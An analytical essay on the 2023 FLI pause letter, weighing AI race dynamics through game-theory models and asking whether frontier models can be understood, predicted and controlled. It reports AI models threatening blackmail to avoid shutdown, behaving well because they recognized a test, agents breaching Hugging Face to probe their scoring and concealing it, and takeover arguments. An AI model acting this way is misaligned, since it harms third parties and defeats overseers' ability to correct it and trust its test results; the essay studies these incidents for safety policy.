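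But the objection is a serious one in the stag hunt, where a lab is careful only as long as it expects its rivals to be. A widely read letter that describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" could lower that expectation. With the invented numbers above, a lab that put the chance of a careful rival at 60% would be careful, but it would stop being careful if its estimate fell to 40%, even if nothing else had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the rhetoric would make no difference, because the lab would be careless anyway. Readers who share FLI's hope that labs would gladly stop together therefore have more reason to worry about the effect of the letter's language than readers who don't.

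Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an MIT event in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Because OpenAI was the leading lab, his statement is a reason to question the letter's claim that labs were racing.

Altman added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that had safety issues of their own. His statement covered only one lab and one model, and nobody outside the company could check it, which is why FLI had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable". Other labs were certainly training models, and Google announced in May 2023 that it was working on Gemini, a successor to the models behind Bard.

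The statement is also more consistent with a race than it first appears. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large lead can take its time, and in April 2023 OpenAI had the largest lead any lab has had on Epoch's index. It lost that lead in February 2024, and three months later it announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The timing may be a coincidence, since when a lab starts training also depends on when it has new chips and data, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI had been waiting because its lead allowed it to.

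## Whether AI systems can be understood, predicted and controlled

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a lab can make its AI completely safe by taking enough time. FLI's letter gives a reason to doubt this. If nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems, taking more time helps a lab only if it uses that time to learn things that nobody yet knows.

Understanding, predicting and controlling something are fairly independent abilities. A meteorologist can understand a storm and predict its path without being able to change it, and a good rider can control a horse without knowing much about its nervous system. Understanding an AI model means knowing which internal processes produce its answers. Predicting it means knowing in advance what it will be able to do and how it will behave. Controlling it means being able to direct, correct and stop it, and controlling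 it "reliably" means being able to do so even in situations its makers did not foresee.

FLI also made claims about both GPT-4 and the "ever more powerful" models that would follow. In March 2023, people could check only the claim about GPT-4. Several generations of successors now exist, so people can begin to judge FLI's forecast about them too.

### Understanding

A programmer who writes tax software can point to the line that works out a deduction. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its rules weren't written by a person. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The program gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training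 on an enormous amount of text, the network can hold a conversation. The engineers can look up any parameter, but they never decided what it should do and generally don't know what it does.

The way a model stores information makes it even harder to understand. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Dozens of layers add to this vector in turn, and the model converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. A concept such as France corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of vectors. It is spread over many numbers, each of which also helps represent other concepts, so examining the numbers one at a time reveals very little.

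By March 2023, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had explained a few mechanisms. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) identified 26 components that a small version of GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That was one narrow skill in a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, and nobody had published a comparable account of GPT-4.

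GPT-4 was poorly understood partly because OpenAI kept details secret. Its technical report left out the model's size, design and training data, citing the competitive landscape as one reason. So the race made GPT-4 harder to understand, but mainly for outsiders. OpenAI's engineers had all this information and still could not understand the model, which is what FLI meant by "not even their creators".

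Interpretability has come a long way since. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a method they call the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words that a model has, so to speak, at the ready. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a simple question: if one changed the vector at some layer by a small amount, how would the model's final vectors change, at that point in the text and later? They average the answer over a thousand prompts:

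*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*.

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. Multiplying a vector by *J*(ℓ) and then by the matrix the model uses to turn final vectors into words gives a ranking of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from how the model uses that word in a particular prompt.

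The words in the ranking often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's model Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" partway through its processing. This alone would only be a correlation, but when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, a single edit swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is understanding in quite a strong sense, because the researchers could identify the internal state behind an answer and change the answer by changing that state.

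The lens covers only part of the model, however. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns that the lens can read, which the researchers call the J-space, hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked what the language was, but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

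The division matters for safety because the lens shows deliberate reasoning but misses what has become automatic. A harmful behaviour that training had turned into a fixed habit might never appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility, and they do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. They list other limitations. The lens finds only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" turns up as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some lists make no sense, those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and nobody knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The work is also a company's study of its own product, though Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model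 whose parameters are public.

FLI's claim that no one could understand these systems was nearly true of GPT-4 but is too sweeping for late 2026. Researchers can now explain some of what a frontier model does, but not enough to rule out what they most want to, such as a concealed plan. This progress is some encouragement to people who hold the race reading, since it suggests that researchers can understand more if they have more time. But the models kept growing while the researchers worked, and it took until 2026 for anyone to describe a structure that had formed in Claude without being designed.

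### Prediction

Labs can predict one property of a new model, its *loss*, very well. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve as labs add computing power, data and parameters. Loss is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is computing power, as long as the model and the data grow in step, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

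OpenAI used a curve of this kind to accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also used slightly larger models to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, so at least some aspects of GPT-4 were predictable.

But a lab cannot tell from an 11% fall in loss whether the new model will be able to plan a cyberattack or talk a customer out of his savings. OpenAI admitted in the same technical report that some abilities were hard to forecast. One example was a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, so extrapolating from them would have suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

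The Future of Life Institute referred to this problem when it objected to models "with emergent capabilities". The term comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In their examples, performance stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

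A month after the letter, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and that a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of a correct token raised to the tenth power:

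| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement can look like a sudden leap when answers are scored only as right or wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, models improved gradually with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

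This explains many of the jumps well, but it helps less with prediction. The right-hand column is often the one that matters, because a program with one wrong line may not run. To predict a jump, a lab would need to know beforehand which smooth measure to watch and at what level the ability becomes useful. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until the loss drops below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Schaeffer later co-wrote a 2024 paper on why predicting abilities had "remained elusive". It found that the score on multiple-choice questions depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, which is difficult to forecast.

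The dispute matters for how much a lab could achieve by slowing down. If the jumps are mostly an artefact of measurement, a careful lab could choose better measures and notice a dangerous ability while it was still weak. If some are real, even a lab with no rivals would sometimes be surprised, although it could make the surprises smaller by scaling up in smaller steps.

Behaviour is harder to predict than ability, because a lab can know that a model is able to write a threatening letter without knowing when it will write one. No scaling law exists for behaviour. Labs rely on tests, and Rendall and colleagues consider even measurements of ability imprecise and often very inaccurate. Tests of behaviour also depend on the increasingly doubtful assumption that a model acts during a test as it will act later.

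Anthropic tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a made-up scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes threatened to expose him. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

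The result suggests that part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognizing a test. It does not prove that the model would blackmail anyone in a real office, because suppressing patterns inside a model is crude and may have side effects. Test recognition is a worse problem for GPT-4's successors than it was for GPT-4, since a more capable model is presumably better at telling a test from the real thing. Labs in a race are reluctant to spend more time on testing, and extra time would not solve the problem unless testers used it to build more convincing tests or to look inside the model.

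### Control

In March 2023 the standard example of an out-of-control chatbot was Microsoft's Bing, which had told a journalist to leave his wife, as Murray (2023) recalls in an article for the University of California. Nobody at Microsoft had asked it to do that. Most of the trouble stopped once Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation. The company could correct and stop the chatbot at any time, but its control was not reliable, because it could not be sure in advance how the chatbot would behave in a two-hour conversation. Microsoft conceded that very long sessions could confuse the model.

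Haste explains much of this episode. With a few more weeks of testing, Microsoft would probably have noticed the effects of long conversations. Another weakness of chatbots at the time had little to do with haste. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that users had found wordings that made almost every chatbot reveal confidential details. A language model receives its developer's instructions and its user's text as one stream of tokens, and has no reliable mechanism for determining which to follow. More than three years later, Rendall and colleagues still referred to extensive evidence that people can manipulate frontier systems.

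*Control Inversion*, a later essay by Aguirre, gives a more exact definition of control that is useful for considering the successors. It says people have meaningful control of a system if they can comprehend it, change its goals, set boundaries to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Microsoft could do most of this with Bing, at least from one week to the next, but Bing overstepped the boundaries it was given.

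Boundaries failed much more seriously in 2026. By then labs were running their models as agents, programs that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July.

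METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology", and that the agents broke out to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. METR concluded, more specifically, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

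On Aguirre's definition, OpenAI lost some kinds of control and kept others. The boundary failed, and OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing until a week after they had done it. As far as one can tell, it could still shut them down, but this did not help Hugging Face because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. The incident shows that the ability to shut down AI agents protects people only if somebody is watching closely enough to use it. It still falls short of the loss of control that people in AI safety worry about most, in which people know what is happening and cannot stop it.

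Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Two of its Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the breaches happened because it had configured the tests wrongly.

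Anthropic's case seems to have begun with ordinary human error. A test of hacking skill instructs a model to break into something, so a model that breaks into the wrong network may just be following instructions. Haste may have contributed, since a lab with more time would have had a better chance of finding the mistake, but unhurried organizations misconfigure things too. The same mistake in a test of GPT-4 would probably have done no harm, because GPT-4 was not good enough at hacking to get far. As models become more capable, a lab's mistakes do more harm, whatever their cause.

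With Hugging Face the nature of the system explains more. OpenAI had not told the agents to investigate the scoring, still less to attack another company for that purpose. Training had produced agents that went after a good score by means nobody had specified, and a lab with no rivals, running the same test with the same agents, would have faced the same tendency. What a slower lab could have done is contain them better and watch them more closely. Both are matters of effort, and in a race effort is scarce. None of METR's findings about the agents' conduct settles whether OpenAI would have made that effort without competitors. (Both labs paused some of their work in the following weeks, which suggests that they thought more care was possible.)

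There is also some evidence that understanding can improve control. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks in terms of things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it thinks. They trained a model on how it would answer if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect on its decisions, but not on the work itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often while working, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those patterns undid much of the improvement. This is one technique tried on a handful of tests, and the researchers do not know how far it generalizes. Even so, someone who holds the race reading expects a patient lab to make this kind of progress.

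### The strong system reading

Yudkowsky thinks a six-month pause would make almost no difference. In *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he calls the pause better than nothing and explains why he did not sign the letter. FLI had worried about systems that compete with people, but Yudkowsky thinks the important change comes when AI is smarter than people. He argues that a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing, because nobody can calculate where those thresholds are.

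He argues that an AI could in principle be built to care about human beings, but that nobody knows how to do it. An AI that didn't care would, in his view, pursue some other goal and treat people as material. If its goals conflicted with ours, we would lose, as a ten-year-old loses at chess to a strong computer program. Engineers normally learn from failures, but this failure would kill everyone, so they would have to succeed at the first critical attempt. AI took more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which is far longer than the letter's six-month pause. He wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium that governments are willing to enforce by bombing a data centre.

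The race plays a minor part in this argument. Yudkowsky writes that many researchers expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue without them, and he asks the rest of humanity to solve this collective action problem for them. Competition thus explains why the labs do not stop, but in his view ending it would save nobody if a single lab then went ahead at its own pace. He does not claim that control is impossible, but he thinks it would take preparation, new science and probably a different kind of AI from "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". A single lab that waited thirty years might meet these requirements.

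Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea how to decode what goes on in those arrays, but researchers have since decoded some of it. The premise about the first critical attempt also looks less secure now. In 2026 labs had serious failures, survived them and investigated them, much as engineers do after a bridge collapses. Yudkowsky can reply that these lessons come from systems too weak to be the critical case. OpenAI may learn little from agents it could still switch off about an AI that would foresee being switched off. The main dispute is whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and nobody has yet been in a position to test that.

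*Control Inversion* goes further than Yudkowsky does. Its subtitle describes superintelligent agents that "would absorb power, not grant it", and Aguirre argues that the lab or country that won the race would not control the system it had built. Control is adversarial, he writes, and the AI would be faster and better at strategy, so people will lose regardless of the constraints they start with. Even a perfectly aligned system would leave its supervisors with little real control, because it would think so much faster and more deeply than they do that they could only approve decisions they had no time to follow. In practice, he adds, labs would not build even the best controls available, because of competition and the commercial pressure to delegate work to AI.

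The last of these arguments is about the race, so Aguirre has not abandoned the combined reading. But the other two apply even to a lab with no rivals, and they support the claim in FLI's FAQ that nobody "wins" by developing such a system.

One can object that Aguirre's definition makes the conclusion too easy to reach. Few passengers understand how an aircraft works, and few heads of government understand everything their ministries do, yet both have as much control as they need. Perhaps boundaries and an off switch would be enough for AI. The argument about speed also seems to assume that humans do all the supervising. Labs hope to have AI systems supervise one another, which would at least let the supervisors keep pace. Yudkowsky dismisses OpenAI's related plan to have a future AI do its "alignment homework", and the difficulty with both plans is that somebody has to control the supervising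 AI. A system only slightly more capable than the people and tools checking it is much easier to control than the one Aguirre describes, so much depends on how quickly labs move from the first to the second.

His claim is about superintelligence, so evidence from the systems of 2026 can't settle it. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the first step, because agents well short of superintelligence already got past the limits OpenAI had set. The support is weak, since OpenAI built those limits for a test and could have built better ones.

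### Minds, machines and companies

Other critics think the whole discussion so far is about the wrong thing. FLI's footnote on the risks of AI begins with a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". The name is the paper's term for language models, which it describes as stringing words together by probability, without reference to meaning. On 31 March 2023 the four responded to the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary.

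Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell object to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it inflates what the systems can do, which leads people to trust the output too much. They also say it misplaces responsibility: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They point to harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the unlicensed use of other people's data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also reject the description of labs as "locked in" a race, which they see as a series of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulators can change. They want rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products do.

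Unusually, this position implies that most of the danger remains in both thought experiments, because it comes from the companies and what they want. A single company with no rivals would have even more power than several companies do, and could still underpay its workers and use artists' pictures without permission. Labs that raced to build perfectly controllable systems could do the same. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, make the general point that the greatest risks of a technology have tended to come from the people who control it.

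Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the letter, published in AI Snake Oil, is more practical. They agree with FLI that misinformation, work and safety are the right subjects, but argue that the letter addresses a speculative version of each. They write that people worry about propaganda machines when the usual problem is careless reliance on a program that produces plausible text. For example, the news site CNET published 77 articles drafted by an automated tool and found errors in 41 of them. People also worry about the end of all jobs, while the workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan add that describing a company's products as otherworldly, as the letter does, gives the company free advertising.

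Much of this criticism is compatible with FLI's claim that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control these systems, since the claim would be the same if the letter called them "programs" instead of "digital minds". Yudkowsky likewise argues in TIME that the danger he describes depends only on how effectively an AI finds ways to reach a goal, not on whether it is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues compare part of Claude's processing to conscious thought in humans, but only in function, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Their results are nevertheless hard to reconcile with the comparison to a parrot, because a model that works out "spider" on the way to "8", and uses one internal representation of France to answer four different questions, is doing more than stringing words together.

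The charge that the dangers were speculative was fair in March 2023, but it now holds only in part. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that new risks would come less from bigger models than from connecting models to other software, and they expected assistants to take harmful actions in the real world. Agents did so in 2026. But Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind hackers turning an assistant against its owner, whereas the attack at Hugging Face involved no hacker and the agents' own developer had not intended it. "Sci-fi" no longer describes the worry that AI systems could escape from a test, although it may still describe the worry about human extinction.

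The point about accountability has held up better. Companies chose to build those agents, run the tests and decide how closely to watch them, and it would be absurd to hold the agents responsible. But a company can be accountable for something it cannot control. A tiger's owner is liable for whatever it does, but that liability doesn't make the tiger any tamer. Liability does make owners more careful, so the critics' remedy would work where care is enough, as it may have been in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Where nobody knows how to make a system safe, an accountable company can be careful only by not building it, and the critics would then be asking for much the same thing as FLI.

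## How the race and the systems' danger combine

If a company can be careful only by not building a system, it has to give up whatever the system would have earned, which is easier if its rivals do the same. So even when a machine causes harm, its makers' incentives may be part of the cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) draw attention to such causes, an approach they call a structural perspective. They object that the usual descriptions of AI risk, as accidents (a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend) or misuse (somebody uses a system to do harm), tend to cover only the last step in a long chain of causes. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

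In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Investigations showed that the car had detected her in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The company had a working means of control and did not use it, which is what a defender of the race reading expects of labs in a hurry. But some of the pressure came from inside the company, and the engineers could have faced that pressure even without competitors.

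*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that if structure is a way of looking at risks rather than a kind of risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Incentives can explain a choice without excusing it, though, and a commenter on the post disliked even calling the crash an accident, because the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety.

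### Effort and knowledge

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a lab that makes a full safety effort removes all the risk. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to add a second number:

chance of disaster = 1 − *k* × *s*.

Here *s* is the lab's safety effort, from 0 to 1, and *k* is the chance that a full effort would succeed. While *s* depends on what the lab is willing to do, *k* depends on what anyone knows how to do. Suppose that labs in a race make an effort of 0.2 and that ending the race would raise it to 1. (The formula and the numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the published models.)

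| What full effort can achieve | Risk during the race | Risk without the race |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 80% | 0% |
| *k* = 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| *k* = 0.1 | 98% | 90% |

Someone who holds the race reading assumes the first row is correct. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, which puts him in the last row or below it, where ending the race achieves very little. In the middle row, ending the race removes a lot of risk but also leaves a lot, as the combined reading predicts.

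Because the formula multiplies the two factors, the blame can't be divided neatly between them. With *k* at 0.5, ending the race cuts the risk from 90% to 50%, and if researchers then learn to make full effort completely effective, it falls to zero. In that order, competition accounts for 40 of the 90 percentage points, or four-ninths of the danger. If the researchers succeed while the race is still on, the risk falls only to 80%, and ending the race then removes all 80 points, or eight-ninths of the danger.

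The two numbers are linked in practice. A lab can raise *s* quickly by assigning more people to testing, but it can raise *k* only by learning more. If the end of the race also gave researchers time to raise *k* from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk would fall to 20% instead of 50%. Much of the case for slowing down depends on this increase in *k*. Multiplying the two numbers is an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one, because half the effort may achieve much less than half the safety.

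### Whether danger slows the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a low *k* doesn't make labs race less hard, even though they too would suffer from a disaster. Adding *k* to the race between two teams reduces the second team's payoff from overtaking and its payoff from staying behind by the same factor, so whichever was larger stays larger. The teams choose only whether to skimp on safety, since the model gives them no option not to build.

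*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds something similar in a model of when to deploy AGI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first AGI has a 30% chance of ruining everyone, whoever deploys it. A successful launch is worth 100 to the lab that goes first and nothing to the other, and ruin means a loss of *D* for each. The expected value is 70 − 0.3*D* for the lab that goes first and −0.3*D* for the lab that waits. Going first is better by 70 however large *D* is, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. At *D* = 1,000, going first has an expected value of −230, but it is still the rational choice because waiting has an expected value of −300. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

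The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the lab would compare 70 − 0.3*D* with zero and would not deploy if *D* were above 233. The danger can therefore deter a lab only if the lab's restraint affects what its rival does. Tan explicitly assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

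The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine how this might work in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The *frontier* is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate called the *hazard* and permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if both firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

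A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's, so if both advance together, both profits grow at *α* − *β*. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Suppose that they are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. They can *pace*, which means advancing at speed *g* and staying on the threshold forever, or they can race at full speed. If the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold, each firm's payoff per unit of its current profit is

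pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

If *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years, pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard *λ* is 0.02 and 7.7 if it is 0.08. Pacing and racing are worth the same when *λ* = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.05 here.

This compares the firms' outcomes only when both do the same thing. An equilibrium requires the stricter condition that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Pacing together can be an equilibrium once the hazard reaches 0.05. But racing also remains one until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)*α*, because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses ground. This upper limit depends on *α* itself, not only on the difference between *α* and *β*. If *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, as in the table, the limit is 0.10.

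| Hazard | Payoff from racing together | Payoff from pacing together | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | 18% | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | 55% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | 70% | Pacing only |

In the first row, both firms would accept an 18% chance of disaster in a decade, which is very high by ordinary standards. An agreement to pace would leave them worse off, because in a disaster they would lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted some of society's losses would pace more readily.

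In the last row, each firm has a selfish reason to slow down for a while, because it gains by doing so even if its rival keeps racing. In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to.

These two rows match the two claims in FLI's FAQ that did not fit together easily. If nobody "wins" by developing an uncontrollable system, labs are in the last row and need no agreement. If their leaders would like to pause but feel competitive pressure not to, they are in the middle row and need one. Both claims can be true of the same labs at different times, since the hazard may rise as systems become more capable.

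The model also allows a rough inference from labs' behaviour to their beliefs. Labs that keep racing may doubt that their systems are very dangerous, or they may know that most of the harm would fall on others. Heavy discounting could also explain the racing, but in this model it matters only if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. With a constant hazard, *r* doesn't affect the regions' boundaries. The inference is weak, because labs in the middle row would also keep racing even if they agreed with everything in FLI's letter.

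Pacing also becomes unattractive if the firms start too late. With a hazard of 0.08, two firms already above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. Otherwise they prefer to keep racing, because they would give up growth throughout the pause and still be exposed to the hazard. This is close to the despair in Tan's model, but here the firms can avoid it by stopping early enough.

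Making systems somewhat safer can make disaster more likely. Suppose that two firms pace when the hazard is 0.08, and an improvement halves it to 0.04. Racing is now worth 11.1 to each firm and pacing only 10, so they race, and the chance of disaster over ten years rises from zero to 33%. The result is extreme because firms in the model know the hazard exactly and agree about it, while real labs do neither. If one lab believes the hazard is 0.02 and another believes it is 0.08, the confident one will race and the worried one may follow. The model also covers only speed and leaves out cutting corners, since nothing a firm does can change when the safety threshold is reached.

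### Hidden progress and distrust

Two firms hold back from racing because each expects the other to notice if it speeds up and to race too. But labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may notice late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which each model stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm can race unseen during that time and gain a lead that it keeps permanently, even after its rival responds. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes racing more tempting.

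How much this matters depends on how dangerous the systems are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a formula for the longest delay at which firms would still keep pacing. With the numbers in the table, that limit is about eight years at a hazard of 0.08, about two years at 0.06, and about five months at 0.052, where racing and pacing are almost equally good. Above the upper threshold of 0.10, firms would keep pacing however long the delay, and below 0.05 they would not pace even without one. So a few months of secrecy would end the restraint only of firms that were already nearly indifferent between racing and pacing.

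That result is probably too reassuring, because this version of the model assumes that a system causes no harm until the firm deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the Claude models that broke into three organizations were still in testing. If systems can do damage while firms are keeping them secret, then secrecy is not only tempting for firms but also dangerous in itself.

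In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine distrust as well as delay. They begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic head Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger ends once both have stopped, because in the model it comes from developing the technology, not from having it.

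If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If there is a delay in noticing, a firm that stops may be left behind for a long time. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, and the disaster is then certain. When the delay is short enough, the firms always stop, though each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, the distance they overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

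Fudenberg and Koh study trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the case they consider, each firm already prefers to stop if the other does. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Surprisingly, at intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because a firm that would quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for it instead of stopping first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is even faster.

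This makes FLI's phrase "locked in" more precise. Two labs with the same values, neither of them reckless, can be unable to leave a race that neither wants because each puts too high a probability on the other being reckless. This is the stag hunt again, with time and uncertainty added. In Tan's model, by contrast, labs are locked in even if they fully trust each other's rationality, since each rationally expects the other to deploy.

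### How much danger the contest adds

None of these models is meant to measure how much of the actual danger comes from competition. Gan tries to quantify it with his model of three racing labs. In that model, half the danger comes from having a powerful system in use and builds up over time. The other half comes from each increase in capability, when nobody yet knows what the new system is like.

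Each month of delay therefore lets researchers learn more about safety before the next step, but it also exposes people to existing systems for another month. Gan calculates the net reduction in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) from an extra month and asks how large it must be for a lab to accept the delay. Labs under a common rule that serves their joint interest accept an extra month if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Racing labs require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much.

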